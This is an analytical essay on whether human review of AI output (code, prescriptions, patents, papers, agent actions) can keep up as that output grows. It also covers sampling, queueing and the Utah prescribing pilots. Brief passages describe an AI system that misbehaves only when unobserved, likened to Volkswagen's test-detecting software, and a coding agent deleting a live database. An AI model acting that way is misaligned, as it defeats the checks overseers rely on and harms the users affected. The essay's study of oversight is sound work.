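A few years earlier, the same six programmers might have had a review load of 6 hours a day and a capacity of 12. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, when it exceeds capacity depends on hiring, as follows.

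| Reviewers hired each year | Years until load exceeds capacity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 15 |

Without further hiring, the benefit of doubling review capacity lasts only as long as the load takes to double, which is 2.6 years at 30 percent annual growth. If the load doubled every six months, a company that doubled its review team would be back where it started after six months. Growth also offsets a one-time cut in the load. Naito calculates that at 30 percent annual growth, even a permanent cut of 95 percent would be offset in 11.4 years.

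The last row of the table also shows that "eventually" may be many years away. A company that hires ten reviewers a year stays ahead for 15 years, although it employs more than 150 of them by then. The load might stop growing before that point. The proposition is mathematically true, but whether it matters to a particular institution depends on numbers that few institutions have collected.

Naito calls the constraint an "uncalibrated hypothesis". He ran simulations in which volume grew by 10 to 27 percent a year and the time per output by 10 to 40 percent. Institutions started with at least half their capacity free and added 10 to 20 percent of the original amount each year. The median institution was over capacity by year five, or within two years when he raised the growth of volume to between 50 and 100 percent. But he chose these ranges himself, and he warns that the results only show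 what follows from them.

The main exception to Proposition 1 is when capacity also grows by a percentage each year. If it grows at least as fast as the load, the load never overtakes it. With people alone, the workforce would have to grow as fast as AI output, which seems hopeless over any long period. The alternative is to make each review faster. If volume grows by 30 percent a year, the time per output has to fall by 23 percent a year to keep the load constant, and after ten years the half-hour review takes about two minutes. It's hard to see how that could still be a proper review unless machines did most of it, and then somebody would have to check the machines.

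The institution may also be able to control the load. Naito restricts his argument to situations where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can settle whether an output is right, a person or organization is accountable for mistakes, and anyone can submit as much as they like. A patent office fits this description well, but a hospital that uses AI for diagnosis doesn't, because the number of diagnoses depends on the number of patients. A company that runs its own coding agents could run fewer of them, although competitors who run more may make that expensive, as Heylighen predicts in his first step. Naito proposes capping submissions from outsiders and charging for them.

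Naito's earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), relied on the stronger premise that human capacity has a fixed biological ceiling. He also assumed that liability stays with people and that AI output grows without limit, and he concluded that only limiting AI output could keep expected losses within bounds. The premise of a fixed ceiling has the same weakness as Heylighen's step from the individual to society. *Flow-by-Flow* avoids this weakness by allowing capacity to grow and showing that it can still fall behind.

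In the earlier paper, Naito also argues that reviewers who read a great deal of AI output may come to treat its style as normal, so that errors in that style no longer strike them as odd. They would then catch a smaller share of errors even when they were attentive and had enough time. This competence gap would grow slowly, and new reviewers would develop it too. The later model leaves this argument out. Naito bases it on theories of how the brain predicts what it perceives and doesn't claim to have followed any reviewers over time, so for now it's a plausible guess.

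### Long waits before the limit

If nothing can take effect without approval, excess load causes delay. If 30 changes arrive each day and the team reviews 24, the backlog grows by six a day and reaches 600 after a hundred days. Little's law, which Naito also uses, gives the average wait as the backlog divided by the number of items completed per day. A change submitted on the hundredth day will therefore wait about 25 working days.

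Queues also form when there is enough capacity on average, because work arrives unevenly. Three changes may come in at once after a quiet morning, and reviewers can't save up the quiet hour and use it later. Queueing theory describes this with utilization, *ρ*, which is load divided by capacity, or one divided by coverage. In the simplest standard model, changes arrive at random, a single reviewer handles them in order, and some reviews take much longer than others. The average wait before a review begins is then

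*L* × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

As *ρ* approaches one, the denominator approaches zero and the wait grows without limit. The table gives the average wait for half-hour reviews, in hours of reviewing time. The last column gives the wait under the same assumptions when six reviewers share one queue.

| Utilization | Coverage | Wait with one reviewer | Wait with six reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
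| 80% | 1.25 | 2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 90% | 1.11 | 4.5 hours | 37 minutes |
| 95% | 1.05 | 9.5 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 99% | 1.01 | 49.5 hours | 8.1 hours |

Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably because a change can go to whoever is free first. More regular review times also help: if every review took exactly half an hour, the single reviewer's waits would be half as long. But waits still rise steeply near full utilization. If reviewers spend two hours a day reviewing, an 8.1-hour wait lasts four working days, even though the team nominally has slightly more capacity than it needs.

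So a team that wants quick approvals has to keep some reviewers idle some of the time, which looks like waste to a manager who wants to cut costs. As utilization rises, the people waiting for approval get impatient, and the reviewers feel the pressure and may well start skimming even while coverage is still above one.

### Reading a sample

The overload argument assumes that somebody has to read every output. Reviewers can instead check a random sample, as auditors do, and estimate the error rate from it.

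The precision of such a sample depends on its size and hardly at all on how much there is to sample from. Suppose reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen outputs and find errors in 300. The best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, with a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The margin comes from the formula 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the size of the sample. The total number of outputs doesn't appear in it, because each random pick has the same chance of hitting an error whether there are a hundred thousand outputs or ten million. (If the sample is a large part of the total, the margin gets even smaller.)

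If the 3,000 outputs contain no errors, reviewers can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, each output has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, and the chance that all 3,000 are correct is 0.999^3000, or just under 5 percent. At higher rates, a sample with no errors is even less likely. As a rule of thumb, *n* outputs with no errors support an error rate below 3/*n*.

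This is a serious problem for the overload argument. If the aim is to know how reliable a system is, AI output can grow a hundredfold without adding to the reviewers' work, so neither compound growth nor Proposition 1 is relevant.

The sample still has to fit within review capacity. The six programmers can review 24 changes a day, so a sample of 3,000 takes them 125 working days. If the company switches to a new AI model in that time, the earlier part of the sample comes from a model it no longer uses.

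An output also counts as "clean" whenever reviewers find no errors, even if it contains some. If they catch a third of errors, like the physicians in Biro's experiment, 3,000 clean outputs rule out only error rates above about 1 in 330. The programmer who can't judge an encryption scheme learns nothing from reading 3,000 of them. Sampling closes a throughput gap but not a competence gap, although a company with fewer items to review can afford a better expert for each one.

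### Disasters too rare to sample

A sample shows how often a system goes wrong, but it doesn't stop errors in the outputs that nobody picked. At ten million outputs a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten thousand errors a day. That may be acceptable if the errors are typos, but suppose that one output in a million is a disaster, such as an instruction that wipes a customer's database. The system then causes ten disasters a day, and a random sample of 3,000 outputs a day includes one only about once every 333 days. By then the system will have caused more than 3,300 disasters. Customers would have reported wiped databases long before that, but some disasters, such as a flaw that lets attackers in unnoticed, can go unreported for months.

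Larger samples help little with such numbers. To show with 95 percent confidence that the disaster rate is below one in a million, reviewers need to check three million outputs and find no disasters. At half an hour per output, finishing in a day would take 750,000 people reviewing for two hours each. To be 95 percent sure of finding a single disaster among the day's ten million outputs, reviewers would have to read 95 percent of them. Naito argues that where errors do severe harm, people care about the absolute number of failures rather than the rate. A company that accepts ten disasters a year has to achieve a lower rate each time its output grows. The sample it needs to demonstrate that rate grows in proportion to its output, so sampling will also exceed review capacity if output keeps growing.

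Reviewers can improve their chances by concentrating on risky outputs, such as code that handles payments or deletes data. Suppose a set of rules flags 1 percent of the ten million outputs, and these 100,000 contain nine of the ten disasters. A sample of 3,000 from this group would include at least one disaster on about 24 percent of days, eighty times as often as before. Reviewers would still miss nearly all of the disasters, and to be sure of catching all nine, they would have to read all 100,000 outputs. The approach works well only when the risky group is small enough to read in full, so it depends on how well people can predict which outputs are dangerous. The tenth disaster is the hardest to find, because it lies among the 9.9 million outputs that the rules class as safe, and a random sample of those will almost never include it.

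A random sample also describes only the conditions at the time reviewers drew it. Suppose a system answers tax questions correctly until the government changes a rule, and incorrectly afterwards. Samples from before the change contain no errors, but the next sample after it reveals the problem almost immediately because the error is now common. Sampling works quite well for failures of this kind if people can correct a day's worth of wrong answers. It would be of little use for a system that trades shares or controls a power grid, where the damage happens within minutes. Many copies of one AI model may also make the same mistake at the same time, so a long record of isolated errors is a poor guide to how many will happen at once.

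A system might also behave badly only in particular circumstances, by accident or by design. Random sampling has an advantage over an announced test because the system can't detect which outputs reviewers will pick. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. This worked because the cars polluted heavily in ordinary driving. If they had done so for only one mile in a million, the road measurements would probably have missed it. Reviewers can look for such rare behavior by creating unusual conditions, but they have to think of the right ones.

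### Moving from full review to sampling in Utah

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which physicians first review every AI prescription and later only a sample. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes the system, which is made by Nolla Health and writes first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the three stages of review, based on the company's announcement. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case involving a side effect or an escalation.

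ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the same overall design but differs slightly in the details, with one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third.

The company can move to the next stage only with written approval from the state, at least 95 percent agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These conditions are weaker than they sound. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. With 500 such patients, it could be as high as about 0.6 percent. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the long-run agreement rate could be between about 89 and 98 percent. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the company already reports that clinicians agree with more than 96 percent of the system's recommendations. Physicians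 who see the recommendation before they form their own opinion may also agree too readily, because of automation bias.

For mild acne this is probably good enough. The system prescribes only creams and other skin treatments, doesn't take severe cases, and chooses from treatments that people have approved in advance. Most mistakes will be slow to do harm and easy to correct, so later review is still useful. Patients can also message a physician at any time. Checking every side effect that patients report is a form of sampling by risk. It spares reviewers the work of selecting cases, but patients can only report what they notice.

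The 10 percent rule makes less sense statistically, because it gives too little information when the program is small and creates too much work when it is large. If the system writes 200 prescriptions a month, the physician reviews 20, and finding no errors in those 20 supports only the conclusion that the error rate is below about 14 percent. If it writes 100,000, physicians have to review 10,000, more than three times as many as they need to establish a rate below 1 in 1,000. The work also still grows with output, so reviewers eventually run out of capacity. At 30 percent annual growth, switching from full review to a 10 percent sample delays that point by just under nine years.

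Other pilots in Utah follow the same pattern with different numbers. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an account by the law firm Dinsmore, describes a program for renewing prescriptions in which physicians verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs and then review a random sample of about 10 percent. Counting each class separately makes sense because a system might handle common drugs well and a rare one badly, and a pooled sample would consist mostly of the common ones. The Utah Department of Commerce sets stricter conditions for Legion, whose system renews psychiatric medication. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of the first 250 decisions and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000 before monthly random sampling begins. The system must also hand a patient over to a clinician immediately if it detects signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania.

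Some critics reject the move to sampling altogether. In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected to a renewal program run by the company Doctronic. It argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complained that in several of these pilots human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous." They have a point, because the state can use a sample to estimate how often the system makes mistakes, but this doesn't help a patient outside the sample whose prescription is wrong. Whether this is acceptable depends on how bad the mistakes are and on whether the patient would otherwise have had a careful physician, a hurried one or none.

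Sampling also requires someone to take responsibility for the unread cases. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla Health* (2026) makes the company responsible for monitoring the system and forbids it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm. This gives the company a reason to look beyond the required sample, at least for mistakes serious enough that a patient might sue.

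### Which checks grow with output

Whether a form of oversight saturates depends on what its workload grows with.

| Kind of check | What the work grows with |
|---|---|
| Approving every output | Output |
| Reviewing a fixed percentage | Output, from a lower starting point |
| Estimating the error rate from a random sample | Nothing, for a given precision |
| Following up complaints and side effects | The number of problems people notice |
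| Showing that not one disaster has occurred | Output, at nearly the cost of full review |
| Approving a list of permitted actions | The length of the list |

Complaints may or may not grow with output. If a system becomes ten times as accurate while its output grows tenfold, the number of complaints stays about the same. If accuracy doesn't improve, complaints grow as fast as output. A company can prevent this growth by fixing the cause of the complaints instead of each instance. For example, when a physician finds that the acne system keeps recommending too strong a cream for sensitive skin, one change to the system corrects all its later prescriptions, however many there are.

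Nolla Health's list of permitted treatments goes further, because physicians can judge each treatment once, before any patient receives it. The system can still choose the wrong treatment for a patient, but it can't invent a dangerous one. A fixed list suits mild acne, where a few treatments cover most cases, but a company that restricted its coding agents to a short list of approved changes would lose most of its reasons for using them.

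## What has happened to review where AI output has multiplied

When reviewers have more work than they can handle, they can let the queue grow, check each item less carefully, or let some through unread. Software is a good place to look for these signs, because AI has greatly increased output there and programmers' tools keep detailed records. On GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, a programmer proposes a change as a pull request. Colleagues can comment on it, ask for corrections or approve it, and then someone merges it into the software.

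Each of these steps leaves a timestamp, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading or how much they understood. Many of the most quoted figures also come from companies that sell tools for managing programmers' work and therefore have an interest in the problem looking large.

### How much more code there is

In a 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research program on how organizations build software, 90 percent of respondents used AI at work, and 30 percent had little or no trust in the code it generates (Google Cloud, 2025).

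Output has grown at very different rates. Cate (2026), in *Is the software factory working?*, describes a company with two engineers where agents write most of the code. The number of merged pull requests there grew 24-fold over six months. The share that were new features fell from 66 to 16 percent, so feature changes grew about sixfold, and much of the remaining growth came from tests and other safeguards. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that Honeycomb went from about 30 merges on its busiest weekdays to about 74, and that by June 2026 AI wrote at least 82.6 percent of its new code. Spotify more than doubled its monthly merged changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

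Companies that publish such accounts are probably not typical. Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers a large sample of 22,000 developers at many companies, though the data come from a vendor that sells software for measuring engineering teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, merged pull requests per developer rose by only 16.2 percent, but the average pull request grew by 51.3 percent. If both averages describe the same teams, each developer merged about 76 percent more changed lines, which is a better guide to the review load than the number of pull requests.

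Epoch AI used AI judges to estimate how long each merged pull request by 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of such work, up from 2 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built differently. But anyone reviewing the output of one of those days still has more than 24 hours' worth of programming to read.

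### Longer waits

A widely repeated claim is that AI increases code review time by 91 percent. Some web pages credit the figure to DORA, but Faros AI lists it as a finding from its own 2025 research. The increase in the company's 2026 report is much larger, and the two reports are hard to reconcile.

| Change from low to high AI use | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +98% | +16.2% |
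| Average size of a pull request | +154% | +51.3% |
| Review time | +91% | +199.6% (average), +441.5% (median) |
| Bugs per developer | +9% | +54% |

The table shows that review time need not rise in proportion to the volume of code. In the 2025 sample, each developer merged about five times as many changed lines, but review time did not quite double. In the 2026 sample, lines rose by about three quarters, but the median review took more than five times as long. Faros AI warns that the samples differ in size and composition, so comparing them doesn't show a trend.

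The review times come mostly from teams' task-tracking systems, so they measure how long a task stays in a stage. If a reviewer writes one comment on Monday and returns on Wednesday, that counts as two days of review, even if she read for only twenty minutes. The median wait before anyone starts reviewing also rose, by 156.6 percent. Such a rise need not mean that a team is in serious trouble, because waits grow much faster than load. In the simple queueing model from the previous section, an increase in utilization from 50 to 72 percent multiplies the average wait by about 2.6, and the team still has more than a quarter of its capacity to spare.

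The size of the changes explains part of the increase, because a pull request that is one and a half times as long takes longer to read. Other causes are possible too, because Faros AI compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. For most teams the high quarters presumably came later, so layoffs, reorganizations or harder projects in the meantime would look like effects of AI. The company also reported only the measures that correlated significantly with AI use, so a measure that stayed flat would not appear. AI agents opened fewer than 1 percent of the pull requests, so the data describe people programming with AI help and offer little evidence about agents that work on their own.

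LinearB, another vendor, has published similar findings. The blog post *LinearB 2026 Engineering Benchmarks* (2026), which covers 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 organizations, reports that AI pull requests take 5.3 times as long to review. LinearB separately tracks how long a pull request waits before someone picks it up, so some of that difference may be waiting. A podcast description, *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, says that AI-assisted pull requests merge at less than half the rate of human ones. This could mean that reviewers are overloaded, but it could equally mean that they are rejecting bad code. Programmers may also abandon more attempts when each one takes almost no effort.

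The evidence from public projects is more mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, collected pull requests from 2,860 GitHub projects with both human and agent authors. The median agent pull request took about 20 minutes to merge in May 2025 and two to three hours by early 2026. Human pull requests slowed too, from about five hours to eight. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, but their merge times stayed largely stable from quarter to quarter.

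Engineers describe a growing burden. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* discusses comments from 1,110 Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. A common complaint was that the time people save by writing with AI goes into checking the result, and that some of the checking falls on a colleague. Pogorelec's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports on a survey by the toolmaker JetBrains, in which teams using AI said that the volume of generated changes slows reviews and makes reliability hard to assess. Such comments are good evidence that reviewers feel the load, but they can't reliably show how large it is.

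Longer waits are the most common sign of pressure on code review, at least in companies. It is harder to tell whether reviewers are past their limit or only much busier.

### How much code nobody reviews

Another popular figure is that 31 percent more code is now merged without review. It also comes from Faros AI, which reports a relative increase of 31.3 percent, so its significance depends on the starting share. An increase from 10 to 13 percent is much less alarming than one from 40 to 53 percent. If the figure refers to the number of unreviewed pull requests rather than their share, it is much less alarming, because developers also merged 16.2 percent more pull requests in total. The unreviewed share would then have grown by about 13 percent, for example from 10 percent to 11.3.

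Faros AI's *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026* explains the increase by saying that reviewers probably cannot keep pace. This is a guess about why people skip reviews, and they may also do so on purpose. In the projects Agarwal and colleagues studied that merge some changes unreviewed, people skipped review for 69 percent of agents' changes to tests but only 25 percent of agents' bug fixes. An exhausted reviewer might let anything through, so this looks more like reviewers saving their time for the changes that matter.

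*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed paper for the EASE conference on software engineering, examined 33,596 agent pull requests from AIDev, a public dataset of AI agents' work on GitHub. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23 percent, and people had visibly taken part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent.

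When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects in that sample for which the data also included human pull requests, 71 percent of the agents' pull requests had a review, compared with 65 percent of the human ones. People took part in 30 and 31 percent respectively. The remaining projects had about 24,000 agent pull requests, of which 74 percent had no recorded review. So most of the unreviewed agent code comes from projects where it can't be fairly compared with human code. Some of these projects may have only one active programmer, so there was no second person to review the code, with or without AI.

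Estimates of the unreviewed share differ widely, mostly because researchers count different things. For example, *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026), included in the table, counts only comments and reviews by outsiders.

| Source | What counts as "no review" | Agents' pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues, all projects | No recorded review by a person or an AI | 61% | not compared |
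| Duma and colleagues, projects with both | The same | 29% | 35% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, mid-2025 | Merged with no human review | over 50% | about 14% |
| Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026 | The same | about 12% | about 14% |
| *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, AIDev | Merged with no outside comment or review | 79% | not compared |
| The same paper, a second dataset | The same | 49% | not compared |

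The difference between 12 and 79 percent depends largely on who counts as a reviewer. Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a bug, reads the result, comments on it and merges it. She is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but she has approved her own work if the agent counts as her tool. Agarwal and colleagues argue that both ways of counting are defensible. They found that in 40 percent of agent pull requests and 22 percent of human ones, the only human in the discussion was the pull request's author.

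*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests a person created together with an AI closed without an explicit review by anybody else. When the AI was the only author, 1.3 percent closed without any comment or review. Perhaps programmers feel they have already checked a change that has their own name on it, but see that a change with only a machine's name on it needs someone to look at it.

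Review by the programmer who gave the instructions is better than no review, because she knows what she asked for and can see whether she got it. But if she misunderstood something when she wrote the instructions, she probably still does, and a second reviewer might not.

The fall from over 50 percent to 12 percent is the clearest evidence in this area against the overload argument. While agents spread through these projects, people checked more of the agents' work. Most of the improvement came from more pull requests getting some review, with only a modest increase in second reviewers. The projects were also willing to let people and agents work side by side, so they may be better organized than most. Still, if more output simply led to less review, the figure should have risen.

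Counting recorded reviews can understate or overstate how much review happened. A maintainer, one of the people who look after a project, can read a change, find nothing wrong and merge it without comment. Someone can also approve a change without reading it.

### Are reviewers looking less carefully?

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compares the first and second halves of each person's reviews for 400 reviewers who had each judged at least ten agent pull requests in 2025. Following the same people avoids the problem of comparing different projects. The share of reviews ending in approval rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between reviewers'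 earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth.

Reviews came later, contained fewer comments and ended in approval more often, as we would expect if reviewers were overloaded. Yu and colleagues think reviewers began approving out of habit as their workload grew. They note that the pull requests weren't getting smaller, and that approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months. Reviewers who handled pull requests from several agents also tended to become more lenient toward most of those agents.

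The agents may instead have improved. All four main agents received updates in 2025, and if their code needed fewer corrections, even a perfectly careful reviewer would approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations statistically and found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did. But experience and date increase together for any one reviewer, so their effects are hard to separate. Reviewers may also have learned to give agents clearer instructions or more suitable tasks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so the evidence for longer waits is stronger than the evidence that reviewers became less careful.

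Comment counts have the same weakness. Agarwal and colleagues found that 50 percent of agent pull requests had no review comments, compared with 38 percent of human ones. But earlier research summarized in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that AI code goes through more rounds of review than human code. The content of the comments has also changed. Duma and colleagues classified about 26 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests as commands to an AI agent, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with under 2 percent on human pull requests. A person who gives such a command may have read the code carefully or may simply have passed along an error message.

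An experiment would answer the question much better than any number of timestamps. Researchers could plant the same errors in pull requests at quiet and busy times and count how many the reviewers catch. They could also compare reviewers with and without long experience of agents.

### More bugs, or just more code?

If people are reviewing badly, more bugs should reach users. Faros AI reports that bugs per pull request rose by 28.7 percent with high AI use. But the size of pull requests also grew by 51.3 percent, so on these averages there were about 15 percent fewer bugs per changed line. The company says it has not yet examined whether the increase remains after adjusting for size. Users still faced more bugs, since bugs per developer rose by 54 percent.

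Its most dramatic figure is a 242.7 percent rise in incidents per pull request, where an incident is a failure in live software. Monthly incidents rose by only 57.9 percent. If both figures describe the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, yet merges per developer rose by 16.2 percent. With a constant number of developers, that increase and the rise in monthly incidents would mean about 36 percent more incidents per pull request. The figures may come from different groups of teams, but the claim that the risk per change more than tripled should not carry much weight.

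Baolin and Harvey report that in DORA's survey, too, higher AI use was associated with faster delivery and less stable software. Google Cloud reports that teams benefit from AI when they get fast feedback and their systems are easy to change piece by piece, while other teams see little or no gain. Faros AI, by contrast, found that teams with strong engineering practices deteriorated as much as the rest. It argues that surveys record how people feel and miss what happens later. The objection is fair, but Faros AI's own before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of AI either.

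Honeycomb reports that its incidents grew roughly in proportion to the number of changes. If its reviewers had become less careful, the risk per change should have risen, unless the code had improved at the same time. So by its own account, the company kept its standards while its output more than doubled. Its customers may be less satisfied, since twice as many changes at the same risk cause twice as many incidents.

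### How some teams kept going

Spotify also had trouble as its output grew. In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, its head of technology, Singer, blames the pace of change and says that sloppy AI code was not among the main problems. He is not a neutral observer, but the company's response fits his explanation. According to InfoQ, Spotify changed how it tests and monitors its software and how it rolls back changes, or quickly returns to an earlier version. None of this requires anyone to read more code. Tests catch some errors before a merge, and a quick rollback limits the damage from those they miss.

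Spotify also skips human review on purpose. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* describes a system that has merged more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes over several years, most of them without a person involved. Because the system makes the same kind of update across hundreds or thousands of components, people can judge the update once and let tests check each copy, so an extra thousand copies add almost no review load. A person who read the same update a thousand times would probably catch very little, so a statistic on unreviewed pull requests would make Spotify look more reckless than it is.

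Cate's two engineers rely on automated tests to decide what gets merged, and the share of feature changes that included their own tests rose from 62 to 89 percent over the period. Human attention still limits new features, because somebody has to decide what the software should do. Work on tests and safeguards is more mechanical and could grow much faster. Tests can only check for failures that a person or machine anticipated, so a weak encryption scheme could still pass them all.

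These teams could all decide what their agents worked on, require them to supply tests, and undo a bad change within minutes. A patent office has much less control over its work, because it must handle whatever applicants submit and cannot test automatically whether an invention is new.

### Patents: a flood of applications and a test of hurried review

Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. He cites trade press reports that linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. However, one month of data isn't enough to tell whether the surge will last, and a few companies filing in bulk could produce a similar jump.

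The office employs roughly 1,700 patent examiners, so the surge comes to about 30 extra applications for each. They won't have to examine them all at once, because applicants in Japan have three years to request an examination, and some never do. For now the surge is evidence of a sudden increase in potential workload, and it is too early to look for worse decisions. If decisions do get worse, it may be 2029 or later before anyone notices.

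The best evidence of what happens when patent examiners have less time is still the American study by Frakes and Wasserman. American examiners get a fixed number of hours per application, about 19 on average, and this allowance shrinks with each promotion. The most senior examiners get roughly half as much time as beginners for a similar application. Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions and found that the same person searched less and granted weaker patents after a promotion.

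A promotion can also bring more independence, and an examiner with less supervision may become more generous, so time might not be the whole explanation. This is still much stronger evidence of shallower review than a drop in GitHub comments, because Frakes and Wasserman looked at the quality of the decisions.

The Japanese surge won't necessarily lead to bad patents. The American office decided how many hours each examiner got. An office with too many applications could keep the hours constant and let applicants wait longer, which would preserve the quality of its decisions. Quality is at risk when managers promise to clear the backlog with the same staff.

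### Scientific papers: reviewers who also use AI

Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. Authors who adopted large language models increased their output by 23.7 to 89.3 percent, depending on their field and background. Some may have adopted AI because they were about to write more anyway, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the whole increase. But even the lower figure would give editors and reviewers a good deal more to read if the authors submit the papers to journals.

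Peer review has an advantage over patent examination because authors can also review. When a conference requires them to, its reviewing capacity grows with submissions, so it can avoid the backlog that builds up when an institution hires a fixed number of reviewers each year. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had about 15,700 submissions in 2024 and 21,600 in 2025, but in 2025 it also had about 20,500 reviewers. Adding reviewers this way lets a conference handle more papers, but it can also mean that more of the reviewers lack the necessary expertise. Such conferences may be running out of experienced reviewers, and a student who has just submitted a first paper may be unable to judge a difficult proof however much time she has.

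AI also lets a reviewer complete the review form without reviewing the paper. Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, were fully AI-generated. AI-text detectors make mistakes, so the share is uncertain. If each paper had four reviews and AI reviews were spread at random, about 61 percent of papers would have at least one AI review, but only about 0.2 percent would have only AI reviews. Almost every paper would still have had a human reader, but many would have had fewer human readers than the records suggest.

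There is some direct evidence that errors get through review. Naito also reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference, contained at least two references that were probably invented by AI. Checking whether a cited paper exists takes no special expertise, so reviewers didn't miss these references for lack of competence. They usually don't check every reference, because until recently authors had little reason to invent one. This is better evidence of old habits of trust than of an excessive total workload, and a simple program could do much of the checking.

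### Bug reports: few in number, expensive to read

Open-source projects let anyone report a security problem, and a false report takes almost no effort to write with AI. Earlier research cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* links AI contributions in general to more pressure on reviewers and more defensive practices in these projects. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a program that many devices use to transfer data, said in July 2025 that about a fifth of the security reports he had received that year were AI-generated junk. Only about one in twenty of all the reports had turned out to describe a real vulnerability, a much lower share than in earlier years.

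The project was getting only about two security reports a week, and its security team had seven members. But several people looked at each report, sometimes for hours, and most of them were volunteers with little time to give. Since about one report in twenty described a real vulnerability, the team had to go through about ten weeks of reports to find one. People also tend to miss rare real problems among long runs of false reports, although Stenberg complained about wasted time and exhaustion and gave no sign that his team had missed any vulnerabilities.

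Later in 2025, the same project received a long list of possible bugs that the security researcher Joshua Rogers had found with AI tools. The list led to dozens of fixes, and Stenberg praised it publicly. Although it was much longer than a typical junk report, it was worth the team's time because so many of the bugs were real.

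## Supervising many AI agents at once

A code change or a patent application has no effect until somebody accepts it, but AI agents also act while they work. They run commands, edit files, send emails and hand tasks to other agents, and a person who reads only the finished product sees little of this. The other half of Heylighen's argument applies here, that people lose control not just because there are so many events but because events move quickly and affect one another.

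### Actions that take effect at once

Suppose the programmer asks an agent to move customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records, changes the software to read the copy, and deletes the originals. But the copying step drops every customer with an accent in their name, and the later steps rely on the faulty copy. Each step takes effect as soon as the agent runs it, so the originals are gone by the time the programmer reads the code. If the agent had only written instructions for the move, she could have taken a week to find the mistake.

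Some harmful actions never show up in the code. An agent can expose secrets just by reading a file, as Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Others are obvious but happen too fast to stop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, mentions a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database.

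A company can make agents wait for a person again by having them ask for permission. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing the requests with an automated check on most plans. Suppose the programmer runs ten agents and each asks for permission 100 times a day. At 20 seconds per request, she spends about five and a half hours a day answering them, and she still has to review the code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people keep clicking "approve" but stop paying close attention.

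### Failures that no single action reveals

Agents can also jointly cause problems that none of them would cause alone. Suppose one agent removes the login page from an internal tool because only people on the office network can open it. The next day, another agent makes the tool available over the internet so that staff can work from home. A reviewer could reasonably approve either change, but together they let anyone open the tool. A reviewer who didn't know about the first change wouldn't catch the problem by reading the second more slowly.

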